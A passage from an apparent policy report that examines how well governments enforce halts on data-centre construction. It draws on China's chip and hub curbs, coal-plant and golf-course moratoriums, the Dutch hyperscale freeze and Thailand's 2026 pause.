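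Case-by-case review gives every developer whose project is more than 30% complete a reason to lobby, and those with the best political connections are likely to do well. Reuters' sources did not explain how regulators measure completion. If they count money spent, buying the foreign chips early can push a project past 30%, so a developer who expects another such order has a reason to buy sooner. Counting finished floor space would remove that incentive, but it would be a poor measure of how much the developer stood to lose.

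The guidance applies widely because most Chinese data centres have received some state funding. Reuters' review of tenders found more than $100 billion in such funding for AI data centres since 2021. But the guidance halts construction only as a side effect, when a developer can't get enough Chinese chips and has to wait for them. Foreign chips removed from a state-funded site could also be moved to a privately funded one without breaching the guidance.

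There is little evidence of compliance. One of the two sources told Reuters that some projects had stopped before construction began, including one in a north-western province that a private company was developing with state funds. This suggests that the guidance had some effect in at least one place, but such projects are the easiest to stop because nothing has been built and there are no machines to remove. Nvidia said that its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% in 2022 to zero, but this is weak evidence of compliance because export controls and earlier Chinese pressure on buyers had been reducing its sales well before the guidance.

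Guangdong's published computing plan for 2026 to 2030 only encourages computing centres to give priority to Chinese chips and does not mention a ban. If there is a ban, it may not apply throughout the province, or officials there may have chosen not to publish it.

### What the localities built

Inner Mongolia looks at first like the clearest case of a region ignoring the curbs. It plans to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing, and projects already operating account for only 7.46% of that, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). The region has 277 exaflops of AI computing power (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), about 17% of the national total. If the remaining money buys computing at the same rate, Inner Mongolia will have about 3,700 exaflops, compared with 1,590 for the whole country at the end of 2025,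 according to the official figure in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

Trivium asked whether expansion on this scale would conflict with Beijing's warnings about wasteful building. But Inner Mongolia is a designated hub, and the plan's details emerged during Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's inspection tour to push the national network forward. A few weeks later the state news agency, Xinhua, published *N China's Hohhot drives green computing power with data center construction* (2026), with approving photographs of construction in the region's main cluster. An official defying Beijing would not normally get that coverage. The 731 billion yuan is also only planned, and the desert projects that Bloomberg examined show that Chinese data-centre plans can be far from producing a working data centre.

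Electricity figures are harder to inflate than investment plans, and they suggest that the hub policy has worked fairly well. *People's Daily* (2026), citing a study organised by the National Energy Administration, reported that computing facilities used 170 terawatt-hours in 2025 and that the eight hubs accounted for most of the growth. Use in the hubs had grown by about 39.5% a year over three years. In Inner Mongolia it had grown by 66.5% a year, which would mean it more than quadrupled.

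Beijing aimed its warnings at towns and counties, so their building is a better test. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) described two examples in July 2026. Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang on the border with Shanghai, had opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data centre with 15 exaflops of capacity, which was due to double. Shatian, a coastal town in the Guangdong city of Dongguan, planned to build a computing park on a barren island by 2030 for 100 billion yuan, about a seventh of the total for all of Inner Mongolia.

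Jiashan is a weak example of defiance, because the planners named the county as part of the Yangtze delta's designated cluster when they fixed the hubs' boundaries in 2022. Shatian is more suspicious. Guangdong is a hub, but its designated cluster is at Shaoguan, in the north of the province and far from Dongguan. Whether the park breaks the rules would depend on how full Dongguan's existing data centres are and whether the project has national backing.

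Jiujiang, in Jiangxi, lies outside the eight national hubs. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that the city subsidises computing and the electricity for it, and has put 1.085 billion yuan into projects from a 2 billion yuan industrial fund that prioritises power and computing infrastructure. They also call Jiujiang a core provincial computing hub. A national rule about hubs is somewhat weaker if provinces can designate their own. However, Jiujiang also has a form of national approval, as one of the first places in a pilot scheme for fast access to computing.

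Other governments have been just as open about their ambitions. In June 2026 Chongqing's municipal government published a plan to have access to 100 exaflops of computing power by 2027, partly by supporting companies that build large clusters in Xinjiang, which is not a hub. Three weeks after the rumours about new guidance, Hangzhou's draft AI regulation proposed building computing networks "moderately ahead" of demand. Officials would probably have worded these documents more carefully if they had believed that Beijing had just forbidden such projects.

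### Why growth is weak evidence of defiance

Beijing appears to want more computing while objecting to bad projects. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, argues that the new five-year energy plan treats computing as a source of demand for surplus wind and solar power. The largest computing clusters are in the regions that waste the most renewable electricity. Ma also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the biggest American cloud companies outspend their four largest Chinese counterparts on AI infrastructure by about eight to one, which gives Beijing little reason to want less building overall.

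Published policy also indicates that Beijing's warnings about data centres are aimed at waste. A commentary by Xiao Yao (2026) notes that the government's work report of March 2026 made very large computing clusters a national infrastructure project. In July, planners required developers to plan new data centres together with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026). A researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that China was shifting from expanding its computing capacity to improving its quality. Beijing has also acted against overbuilding in other industries, including a pause on battery plants in 2026, so its warnings about data centres are probably sincere.

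Utilisation figures measure different things, which makes it hard to tell how much capacity is wasted. The 50% rule counts filled racks, but a tenant can rent a rack and leave its machines idle. The vice-president of a company that runs part of the national supercomputing network told *Guiyang Daily* (2026) that utilisation across the network had risen from under 50% to full load once his industry began sharing work between sites. He was promoting the network, so he may have overstated the later figure, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how empty it had been. According to the same article, the fault lay with regions that built for themselves and left China with isolated "islands" of computing.

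Meanwhile, the largest customers can't get enough computing power. Tencent's cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, told *China Securities Journal* (2026) that the company had always been somewhat short of it. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025 and missed its target, which the company's president attributed to a shortage of chips. A glut and a shortage can coexist if much of what local governments built is old, badly connected or full of the wrong processors. In that case, both a county that stops building poor data centres and a hub that builds good ones as fast as it can are obeying Beijing.

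Local governments still have reasons to build data centres. The Straits Times reported in *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* that residents near the main data-centre zone in Guizhou, a poor and heavily indebted hub province, credit the zone with bringing roads, jobs and customers. Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University doubts that data centres create much employment outside their own sites, but local leaders may prefer to believe the residents.

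Proof of defiance would require more specific evidence than growth, such as a large ordinary data centre being built outside the clusters in a city whose racks are less than half full, or a site where work began without an energy opinion. Occupancy figures for Dongguan and Jiujiang would be a good start. Until such evidence appears, the curbs seem to have partly succeeded in steering where computing goes, but it remains unproven that they have stopped anyone from building it.

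### Energy inspection as a lever

The authorities can use energy rules to constrain data centres both before and after they open. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and other overheads add 20% to the computers' own use. Shanghai's energy-saving plan for 2026 to 2030 caps new computing facilities at that level. Since 2026, existing data centres in the city of Beijing have had to pay a higher price for their excess electricity use if their PUE was over its limit in the previous year.

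On 11 August 2026 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, which had collected the anti-mining pledges four years earlier, issued a notice on that year's industrial energy-saving inspections, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026). The notice covers computing facilities with 800 or more standard racks and lists 94 of them by name. Chinese statistics count a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is about 2 MW of computing equipment. Fallow Lane would be fifty times that size, so the notice would cover it unless its owner split it up.

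Each operator had to check its own 2025 energy use against the legal limits and deliver two stamped paper copies of the results by 11 September. The commission would then review the reports and use them to decide which sites to visit. This saves inspectors' time, but an operator who falsifies the figures convincingly is less likely to get a visit. The commission forbade concealment and forgery, but it could not visit every site because the State Council had instructed it to restrain inspections of businesses.

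The list may be more useful to an enforcer than the reports because it names individual buildings as well as companies, including 16 buildings that belong to China Telecom's Shanghai branch. Data centres linked by name to the operator GDS appear under nine different companies across this list and a shorter one of 17 facilities due for closer scrutiny. An investigator looking for a parent company's other sites, as at Fallow Lane, would already have a written record of them.

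Energy inspection is an indirect way to halt computing projects, though. It tests whether a data centre wastes electricity, so an efficient one that should never have been built would pass. It also covers only data centres that are already running, and it is slow. A data centre that ignored an order to switch off in January 2025 would not have had to report that year's electricity use until September 2026.

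## Halted coal plants and golf courses in China

Hardly anyone has measured compliance with halt orders against data centres, but outside researchers have measured it for coal-fired power stations and golf courses in China. In both cases the central government ordered a halt to large projects that local governments had approved and wanted, and the researchers used satellite images and official lists to work out how many went ahead anyway. Economists have also tracked what power plants do during and after central inspections. This evidence is relevant to computing because a halt order against a Chinese data centre would pass through much the same ministries and provinces, and the officials handling it would have the same career incentives.

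### Handing approvals to the provinces

Until late 2014, a company that wanted to build a coal-fired power station in China needed approval from the NDRC in Beijing, which could take years. The State Council then gave the decision to the provinces, and in March 2015 the environment ministry handed over its approvals too. *Tsunami Warning* (Shearer, Yu and Nace, 2018) reports that the aim was for provinces to match new plants to local demand while Beijing set the overall limits.

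China had more coal plants than it needed, and by 2015 the average plant was running less than half the time, but the provinces approved more anyway. Construction permits rose from about 5 gigawatts (GW) a month to 15 GW. For scale, 1 GW is ten times what Fallow Lane would draw. Shanxi, a coal-mining province, immediately approved two projects that the environment ministry had vetoed over pollution, then approved 21 similar ones in seven months. Provinces also gave retroactive permits to 15 GW of plants that had been running illegally for years.

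Companies kept applying because the rules protected them from the glut. Regulators gave the coal plants in a province roughly equal running hours at a fixed price, so a new plant could make money by taking hours from older ones. Ren, Branstetter and colleagues explain in *Why Has China Overinvested in Coal Power?* (2019) that slow approval in Beijing had limited such construction. One plant's chief executive told them that if his firm did not build, others would.

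To measure the handover's effect, Ren and colleagues collected records of 313 approved projects in 30 provinces between June 2013 and March 2016. They compared each province's monthly approvals before and after November 2014, adjusting for season, profit per unit of electricity and plant running hours. Approvals rose by about 360 MW per province per month from an average of 120 MW, a fourfold increase. A second model, better suited to data in which 80% of the monthly entries are zero, showed an increase of about threefold.

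Every province received the authority to approve coal plants in the same month, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Part of the surge also came from provinces quickly granting permits that had been waiting in Beijing for years. The differences between provinces are better evidence that local interests mattered. After the handover, each extra million tonnes of coal that a province mined per month was associated with another 15 MW of approvals per month. Before the handover, local coal output had made no detectable difference to approvals. Nationally, this effect accounted for 54 GW in 2015, about a quarter of all the capacity approved that year. Provincial leaders were apparently using power stations to create demand for local coal. A province with surplus electricity has a similar reason to approve data centres.

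### What the satellites showed

Beijing started trying to undo the surge in March 2016. It told 13 provinces to stop approving coal plants and 15 to delay building ones they had already approved. It also introduced a "traffic light" system in which a red light meant no new projects. All but four provinces got a red light at first. In 2017 the energy regulator named individual plants that should be postponed, slowed or stopped.

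CoalSwarm, a campaigning research group that keeps a database of the world's coal plants, checked the results in July 2018. Shearer and colleagues worked out which plants each order covered, then looked for them in permit records, Chinese news reports and dated satellite images from Planet Labs. If they found that a plant Beijing had told to slow or postpone construction had progressed after the order, they classed it as under construction. Otherwise, they classed it as on hold.

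Their results, in gigawatts, are as follows. Some plants appear under two orders.

| Order | Covered | Still seeking permits | Still being built | On hold, part-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016: no new approvals or construction through 2017 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2016: red-light provinces | 269 | 37 | 48 | 1 |
| September 2016: cancellation of new projects | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2016: limits on plants that export power to other provinces | 24 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
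| January 2017: letters asking provinces to postpone or cancel named plants | 98 | 7 | 12 | 31 |
| September 2017: named plants to slow down | 57 | 0 | 29 | 20 |
| September 2017: named plants to stop until they fix their permits | 35 | 0 | 11 | 20 |

Without the double counting, the orders covered 512 GW. Of this, 107 GW was still being built and 44 GW was still going through permitting. Another 57 GW was half-finished, and CoalSwarm expected developers to complete it eventually. The remaining 300 GW or so, roughly 60%, had stopped advancing. CoalSwarm wanted the other plants cancelled and put less emphasis on this figure, but it suggests that the orders had a substantial effect, even if developers would have dropped some of those projects anyway in such a crowded market.

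The orders worked best on projects that had barely begun. None of the 13 GW that Beijing cancelled in September 2016 went ahead, but those projects had not met the conditions for construction. In September 2017 Beijing ordered a slowdown of other projects, but construction continued at close to its old pace on about half of that capacity. Images from July and November 2017 show that construction at the Shangluo power station continued straight after Beijing ordered it to stop.

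Of the 35 GW that Beijing told to stop over permit problems, 11 GW was under construction again by July 2018. Shearer and colleagues could not tell from the images whether the owners were defying the order or had quietly obtained an exemption. Many plants in red-light provinces were certainly legal, because the policy exempted plants that heated homes, exported power from designated coal regions or served poor districts. Heating was the most common exemption, which gave developers an incentive to include it in their plans.

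CoalSwarm's headline figure of 259 GW under development was larger than any of these, and others disputed it, as Lavery notes in *CoalSwarm research suggests 259 GW of coal-fired capacity being built in China*. The BBC's *China coal power building boom sparks climate warning* reported that building work had restarted at hundreds of power stations. But the 259 GW included 76 GW on which construction had not begun and the 57 GW on hold, as well as plants that no order covered. Dialogue Earth's *China is building coal power again* gives a narrower figure that is better for judging compliance: 46 GW of shelved or suspended capacity that satellite images showed under construction. That is still about as much power as 460 Fallow Lanes would use.

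Satellite images showed development continuing at nearly half of 170 GW of suspended projects, according to a later report cited in Caixin Global's *China’s Renewed Embrace of Coal Power Bucks Global Trend* (2019). Construction had already begun on about 50 GW of that. The Sierra Club (2019), an American environmental group, reported that developers had restarted dozens of suspended plants without announcing it.

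### The grid as a backstop

Beijing had more success controlling which plants could connect to the grid. It barred the 57 GW on its slow-down list from connecting in 2017, and new capacity coming into service that year fell to 38 GW, from an average of 61 GW a year over the previous decade. An owner who ignored the order to slow down could therefore finish a power station and earn no income from it.

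But some of that drop was only on paper, because builders also completed plants in 2017 that would not count as new capacity until they were connected to the grid. China had promised to keep its coal fleet under 1,100 GW through 2020. In mid-2018 it had 993 GW operating and 126 GW under active construction, which together would exceed the limit. The simplest way to keep the promise was to delay the official opening of finished plants, and Shearer and colleagues thought officials were doing this. Builders and mayors are usually the ones who comply only on paper, but here the central government had a reason to do so too.

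A ban on connecting to the grid also has less effect on a plant that supplies its owner directly. Aluminium producers in Shandong province had built many power stations for their own smelters, often without permits. Inspectors found that one producer, the Weiqiao group, had illegally built 45 generating units since 2013. The province let 33 of them keep running once their paperwork was complete and ordered the other 12 to stop. Satellite images showed no activity at those 12 sites from March 2018. In September 2017 the energy regulator told Xinfa, a rival producer, to stop both running and expanding a 3,960 MW power station, but images up to February 2018 show it doing both. A grid ban would similarly have less effect on a data centre with its own gas turbines.

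The case for the halts also depended on China having too much electricity, so a shortage could give supporters of a suspended project a better argument for reviving it. After power shortages in 2020 and 2022, many provinces again saw coal plants as a reliable way to reassure policymakers, according to Carbon Brief's *Why China is still building new coal and when it might stop*, although the shortages owed more to an inflexible grid than to a lack of power stations.

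### The golf moratorium

Beijing began trying to restrict golf courses before it tried to restrict coal. In 1993, the government first told localities to stop or delay building the courses, which use farmland and a lot of water. *Spatio-Temporal Evolution, Influencing Factors, and Diffusion Model of Golf Courses in China* (Jin, He and Chen, 2020) reports that about three times as many courses opened from 1995 to 1997 as from 1984 to 1994. A second ban in 1997 worked only briefly.

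In 2004 the central government froze all new golf courses. The number in China then rose from 178 to 528 by 2013, according to Probe International's *Ten years later*. Openings peaked at 57 in 2009. That figure is probably an undercount, because Jin and colleagues had opening dates only for courses that survived the later closures.

Enforcement was difficult because the officials who should have reported the golf courses had often made them possible. The courses themselves were easy to see from the road, and China's first modern one covers 157 hectares. The South China Morning Post reported that local authorities profited from selling the land. The Macau Daily Times describes courses that developers presented as parks, often with officials' tacit approval. One "public sports park" was a golf course with 58 villas.

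Eleven central government departments launched a joint campaign against illegal golf courses in April 2011, as Xu reports in *Crackdown sees 111 golf courses closed* (2017). It seems to have achieved little in its first few years. At least 12 courses in Beijing closed in the last four months of 2014, according to China Daily's *Regulating golf in China* (2015), and in March 2015 the NDRC ordered 66 courses across the country to close at once. New openings fell sharply from 2014.

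The most likely explanation is that golf had become personally risky for officials. Xi Jinping's anti-corruption drive had revealed that businessmen often used the sport to bribe officials, according to Caixin Global's *China Closes Fifth of Nation’s Nearly 700 Golf Courses, Government Says* (2017). In 2015 the Communist Party warned its 88 million members not to play. In WGBH's *China's government tightens its grip on golf, shuts down courses* (2017), the manager of a Shanghai club says inspectors arrived unannounced and went through the club's computers day by day to see which officials had played, with whom, and how much they had spent. An official who helped a golf developer in 2004 could expect land revenue and perhaps a free membership, but ten years later the same relationship could attract a corruption investigator's attention.

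Other changes explain less of the slowdown in golf course building. The 2011 campaign brought the departments together well before building slowed, so coordination alone was not enough. Beijing also began to judge courses one by one, but many coal plant owners kept building after Beijing named their plants individually in 2017. A weaker market may have contributed. Jin and colleagues link the spread of golf mainly to income, transport and openness to foreign business, but they did not measure the effect of policy separately.

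Even the successful crackdown on golf courses let most developers keep what they had built. In January 2017 the NDRC announced its decisions on 683 courses. It ordered 111 to close, required 18 to withdraw from land they were occupying improperly, cancelled 47 projects, and told the other 507 to make changes. According to the National Golf Foundation's *Golf in China*, 11 of those 507 closed voluntarily, leaving 496 legal courses, about 50 of which had not yet opened.

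If 178 courses existed before the freeze, about 505 of the 683 were built after it. *Chinese central govt moves to enforce 2004 golf course ban retroactively* (Phillips, 2015) gives a similar estimate of close to 500 projects. Even if all 187 closed courses had been built after the freeze, about 63% of the developers who ignored the moratorium would have kept their projects. A developer considering whether to ignore the next moratorium would probably remember that most violators had succeeded, and could draw the same lesson from the retroactive permits for illegal power stations.

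### After the inspectors leave

From 2016 Beijing also sent inspection teams to every province to check whether local leaders were enforcing environmental law. Serving or recently retired officials of ministerial or provincial rank led the teams, which typically spent a month questioning officials, taking complaints from residents and making spot checks. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* that the first round held 18,199 officials accountable and led to the detention of 1,527 people. It also produced 29,000 pollution cases and 1.43 billion yuan in fines. The fines averaged only about 49,000 yuan a case, so the threat to an official's career probably mattered more for most people involved.

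The inspections reduced pollution only temporarily. Karplus and Wu (2021), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, matched the inspectors' arrival dates to frequent measurements of sulphur dioxide at coal-fired power plants. Concentrations fell by 25% to 27% during inspections, then returned to their previous level over about two months. Some plants had cut pollution partly by generating less electricity, and after the inspectors left, these plants generated more than they had before the inspections. Allowing residents to complain about polluting plants did not make the improvement last.

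In the 2020 version of Karplus and Wu's paper, pollution rebounded earlier at coal plants owned by the central government than at plants answerable to the city. A city may find it easier to keep pressing a company it controls than a national company whose managers report to Beijing. If so, giving a halted data centre to a central state-owned enterprise would not guarantee that it stayed off.

Results for whole cities are less clear. Feng and colleagues used daily data from 285 cities and found that the air quality index, on which higher numbers mean dirtier air, fell by about 2.7 points when inspectors arrived. That is about 3% of the average of 79.5, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. Four of the seven weather and holiday measures they checked also changed abruptly at the same time, so the weather may explain some of the fall. The index gradually rose again over roughly three years,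 although sulphur dioxide and coarse dust stayed lower. An earlier study, *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?*, found no significant fall in sulphur dioxide.

The power-plant results are the most useful for thinking about halt orders because the measurements came from the sites that inspectors were trying to change. Complying for a month is a small commitment for a plant operator, who can switch the pollution controls off again in an afternoon, while demolishing an illegal golf course is much harder to reverse.

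### How far a data centre resembles a power station

Coal plants are a good comparison for data centres on timing, because the largest AI data centres take roughly as long to build. Chinese rules give builders 24 months to complete a 300 MW coal unit and 26 months for a 600 MW one. A developer who got a permit in November 2014 and started at once could have been two-thirds finished when the first halt orders came in March 2016, and completely finished by the time Beijing began naming plants. A government that took 16 months to react to a data-centre boom would likewise be trying to halt projects that could already be mostly built.

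Satellite images would show less of a computing project than of a golf course, whose most expensive parts are visible from above. CoalSwarm's method would work at Fallow Lane until the roof was on, but workers would then install the servers, about two-thirds of the cost, indoors. If two satellite images showed the same roof, the method would classify the project as on hold even if lorries were delivering chips every night.

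Servers can also be moved, unlike boilers and fairways. This makes a halt easier for a data-centre owner to accept, because a company that abandons the building can still sell the chips or use them elsewhere. It also makes the halt less effective, because the servers from a half-built data centre may be running in another province a month later, whereas a halted, half-built coal plant adds no generating capacity anywhere.

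An order to switch off a finished data centre is closer to the pollution inspections. Operators can shut down servers before a visit and restart them the same evening. They could then run the delayed jobs, much as the power plants made up for lost output. Inspectors who came once a month would learn little about what happened between visits, so they would need to monitor the site's power use continuously.

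### The battery pause of 2026

In September 2026 China suspended construction of new factories for vehicle and energy-storage batteries until a review of the industry's capacity at the end of the year, as Lu reports in *China Pauses New Battery Projects Pending Capacity Review* (2026). Between January and July, companies had signed about 100 expansion projects with a combined annual capacity of 2,608.5 gigawatt-hours, compared with China's total battery output of 1,755.6 gigawatt-hours in 2025.

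Beijing appears to have left half-built projects alone when it paused new battery factories. The Straits Times' *China halts new battery factories on capacity concerns* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper report that projects already approved or under construction should go ahead, while those still in planning could be suspended. That avoids most of the trouble Beijing had with coal. But the pause doesn't stop factories that are already approved or under construction from adding capacity, and companies that expect another pause have a strong incentive to get approval early.

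Beijing may have limited that rush by acting before it said anything publicly. China Economic Review's *Beijing freezes plant approvals for energy-storage batteries* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that window guidance had prevented companies from adding storage-battery capacity since May. But regulators had warned manufacturers twice earlier in the year, so some of the 100 projects may have been attempts to act before a freeze. If Beijing paused data centres on the same terms, Fallow Lane would open on schedule, and only developers without approval would have to wait.

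## National pauses in the Netherlands and Thailand

In 2022 the Netherlands paused very large data centres that did not yet have permits and let those with permits go ahead. China's later battery pause had much the same terms. In September 2026 Thailand tried to go further by pausing buildings already under construction, although it had no legal power to stop them.

### The Dutch freeze

Dutch municipalities normally use binding land-use plans to decide what companies may build. The national government can set rules for those plans, but drafting the rules takes time, and developers can get permits under the old ones in the meantime. To prevent this, the minister can issue a *voorbereidingsbesluit*, or preparatory decision, announcing that a rule is coming. From that day, local authorities must put new building applications of the kind concerned on hold.

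Hugo de Jonge, the minister for housing and spatial planning, ordered a pause on "hyperscale" data centres on 16 February 2022. The order, Staatscourant's *Voorbereidingsbesluit hyperscale datacenters* (2022), took effect on publication, with no right of objection or appeal. It defined a hyperscale data centre as one that covers more than 10 hectares and has a power capacity of 70 MW or more. The pause applied everywhere except in the municipalities of Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland, where Microsoft and Google already had sites.

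A preparatory decision lasted only nine months, so the government issued a second in November 2022 and a third in August 2023. The permanent rule, in Staatsblad's *Besluit van 20 december 2023, houdende wijziging van Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2023), replaced these decisions on 1 January 2024. It kept the original cut-off date, so authorities could never grant a hyperscale application filed after 16 February 2022. Developers therefore gained nothing by rushing to apply while officials wrote the rule. They could only have rushed to apply in the nine weeks between the coalition agreement that announced tighter controls and the freeze.

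The permanent rule applies to municipalities. Their land-use plans may allow a hyperscale data centre only around the port of Eemshaven in Het Hogeland or at the Agriport A7 business park in Hollands Kroon. The rule does not bind a developer until the municipality has changed its plan. A draft gave municipalities one year to do this, according to a ministry note in Officiële bekendmakingen (2022), but the government extended the deadline to 2032 after their association complained that the rule was hard to carry out.

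A reluctant municipality could have used those eight years to grant permits under its old plan. To prevent this, the government used another preparatory decision to add a temporary ban to the local plans themselves. The ban would last until each municipality changed its own plan. If a municipality granted a permit anyway, the national government could suspend or annul it, which is the power the ministry in the Fallow Lane example would need.

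The rule also addresses two of the local motives described earlier. Municipalities can pass on compensation claims to the national government, so they don't pay for a national decision. Because the ban covers nearly the whole country, a mayor who enforces it need not worry that the next town will take the project. The government said it acted nationally partly to prevent this competition.

Some of the resistance came from the two municipalities where building was still allowed. Het Hogeland's leaders objected to being one of them, according to Omroep Het Hogeland's *Gemeentebestuur maakt bezwaar tegen kabinetsbesluit over bouw hyperscale-datacenters* (2022). Members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, pointed out that Hollands Kroon was not entirely happy either. Both can still refuse projects under their own rules. Microsoft has since proposed another campus at Agriport, on land zoned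 for hyperscale use, in its *Information market 3 december 2025* (2026).

### Zeewolde

The freeze did not settle the country's best-known data-centre dispute, which was over Meta's plan to build a hyperscale data centre in Zeewolde, a farming municipality on reclaimed land east of Amsterdam. The municipal council had changed its land-use plan to allow the project. Zeewolde was not one of the two exempt municipalities, but Computable, a Dutch IT publication, reported that the February decision did not affect Meta's project. This was probably because the council had voted in December 2021 and the freeze applied only to later applications.

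The national government's main power over the project came from the state's ownership of part of the site. Meta needed the state to sell it that land and the municipality to grant planning approval. The state could refuse to sell without first passing a planning law. Meta suspended the plan in March 2022 and later dropped it, before the state had sold the land. Opponents of the project had just done well in Zeewolde's local elections, so it is hard to say how much the state's position contributed to the outcome relative to the vote.

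Land ownership gave the government a strong means of stopping the project, but only because the state happened to own part of the site. If farmers had owned all of it, the government would have needed another way to stop a project that the municipality had approved. The permanent rule does not depend on the state owning land. Zeewolde lies outside the exempt areas, so it would have to remove any remaining provision for an unbuilt hyperscale data center from its plan.

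### Three towers in Amsterdam

In January 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Microsoft would be the only user of a data centre in Amsterdam's western port area, housed in three 85-metre towers developed by the British company Pure DC. Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam* relays the report and describes the three separate permits as a way around the hyperscale ban. In the version that spread abroad, CNA reported that Microsoft won approval that month because each tower was below the threshold.

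The province of Noord-Holland, which had granted some of the permits, told provincial councillors that "these three separate data centres" did not legally meet the criteria for a hyperscale, according to DutchNews' *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026).

In April 2026 the housing minister gave parliament a different explanation, in written answers published in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026). The Dutch ban applies only to a data centre that meets both a power threshold and a size threshold. Each tower has a 33 MW grid connection, and the total of 99 MW is well over the power threshold, but the three towers together cover only 2.2 hectares, far below the size threshold. The project would therefore fall outside the ban even if the towers counted as one data centre, so it is not simply a case of threshold splitting.

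The usual remedy for threshold splitting is an aggregation rule, which counts connected buildings as one project. The Dutch rule includes one, which applies to buildings that stand in the same area, function as a single whole and have a geographical, technical, functional or organisational connection. Three neighbouring towers for one user would probably count as one project, but the table shows that this would make no difference. The table's entry for Fallow Lane uses the government's assumption that a single-storey data centre of about 70 MW covers about 10 hectares.

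| Project | Power | Ground covered | 70 MW or more? | Over 10 hectares? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Amsterdam tower | 33 MW | about 0.7 ha | No | No | No |
| All three towers counted together | 99 MW | 2.2 ha | Yes | No | No |
| Fallow Lane on one floor | 100 MW | about 14 ha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fallow Lane as two neighbouring halls, counted separately | 50 MW each | about 7 ha each | No | No | No |
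| The same two halls counted together | 100 MW | about 14 ha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fallow Lane on two floors | 100 MW | about 7 ha | Yes | No | No |

The Dutch aggregation clause works as intended on the two neighbouring halls. It would not work if the developer put them in different towns, because it combines only buildings in the same area, whereas US export rules can count linked data centres together. The clause also doesn't prevent a developer from adding capacity by building upward. At the density of the Amsterdam towers, about 45 MW per hectare, a developer could put 450 MW on 10 hectares, more than four times Fallow Lane's capacity, without the site counting as a hyperscale data centre.

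The government acknowledged this gap in its explanatory note to the permanent rule, which states that multi-storey data centres can fit more power onto less land and places them outside the definition. The government was trying to protect open land as well as the grid, and a tower in a port takes up little land. Some senators had asked in 2022 why the threshold was not 5 hectares, but even that would not have covered the Amsterdam towers.

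The first version of the aggregation clause, in the February 2022 decision, was broader, perhaps by mistake. It covered any group of data-centre buildings that functioned as a single whole, and the clause itself set no minimum size. Read literally, it would have included the three towers and two linked sheds. By June the government had added the size and power conditions, in a draft published in the Staatscourant (2022).

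The argument that the project was lawful also depends on when its building permit was granted. The developer applied for the permit in December 2019 and received it in November 2020, more than a year before the national freeze. The July 2025 permits covered environmental matters and changes to the facade and water tanks. The minister said the authorities could not have weighed a ban that did not yet exist, and that the project would fall outside the ban even if the developer applied today. She knew of no way to revoke the permit unless new environmental law applied, although an appeal against the environmental permits was still pending.

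The developer applied during Amsterdam's own one-year freeze on data centres, which the city had imposed in July 2019. The city granted the permit about four months after the freeze was due to end. The minister gave both dates but did not explain how the city had handled the application in between. DutchNews notes that the project was first announced in 2016, which may have helped it.

Critics have a stronger argument when they appeal to the ban's purpose. Running continuously, the towers would use about 0.87 terawatt-hours a year, which the minister equated to the output of 22 large offshore wind turbines. The strain on the grid would be the same whether the servers were in one building or three, or on one floor or ten. This is a reason to adopt a different rule, but the developer did not need the split to avoid the existing ban. The dates also give no reason to think it designed the towers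 around a threshold the government announced two years later.

Parliament has since passed a motion in which it asked for more control over future cases, and the cabinet agreed to study whether it needs additional policy. A developer planning a similar project would already find it harder to get electricity, because since April 2024 priority rules for the congested grid have favoured housing and other public needs over commercial data centres. The Amsterdam developer had reserved its capacity before the queue began.

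### Thailand's pause

Thailand was still encouraging investment in data centres a few months before it tried to pause them. On 6 May 2026 its Board of Investment (BOI), which grants incentives to investors, approved three data-centre and hosting projects worth 913 billion baht (about $27 billion), according to its *Thailand Approves $29 Billion Investment Wave as Data Center Demand Surges* (2026). TikTok accounted for 842 billion baht of that. Ekniti Nitithanprapas, the finance minister, chaired the board's meeting. On 4 September he chaired the first meeting of a new data-centre committee, which decided to pause 49 projects under construction and 117 awaiting approval.

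Thailand's government asked developers to cooperate in suspending construction of 49 data centres, though early reports described this as an order. Danucha Pichayanan, who heads the state planning agency and had briefed the press on the decision, said "we don't have the power to suspend the construction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts*. Bloomberg's account, in The Straits Times' *Thailand freezes 49 data centres as resource fears escalate* (2026), had reported that the government was suspending construction of the 49. The Thaiger's *Thailand pauses data-centre approvals while it writes new minimum standards* reported that Thailand had temporarily stopped building data centres.

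The committee was three weeks old. The regulation that created it, which took effect on 14 August, limited its job to proposing policies, standards and guidelines, according to The National Law Review's *Implementation of New Regulatory Regime for Data Centers* (2026). A bill before parliament since July would require every data centre to hold a licence from the digital minister, but until it passes, the minister has no such licence to suspend.

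The 117 other projects were much easier to stop because they needed a decision from the state, which agencies could withhold. Bangkok's governor, for example, put three applications on hold until national standards were ready.

The freeze on approvals probably affected far fewer real projects than the headline number suggests. Ekniti later said more than 110 applicants had asked for over 30,000 MW of electricity, but only about a quarter or fewer had genuine investment plans, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand sets noise, water use limits for data centres*. A quarter of 117 is about 29.

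### Indirect pressure on the 49

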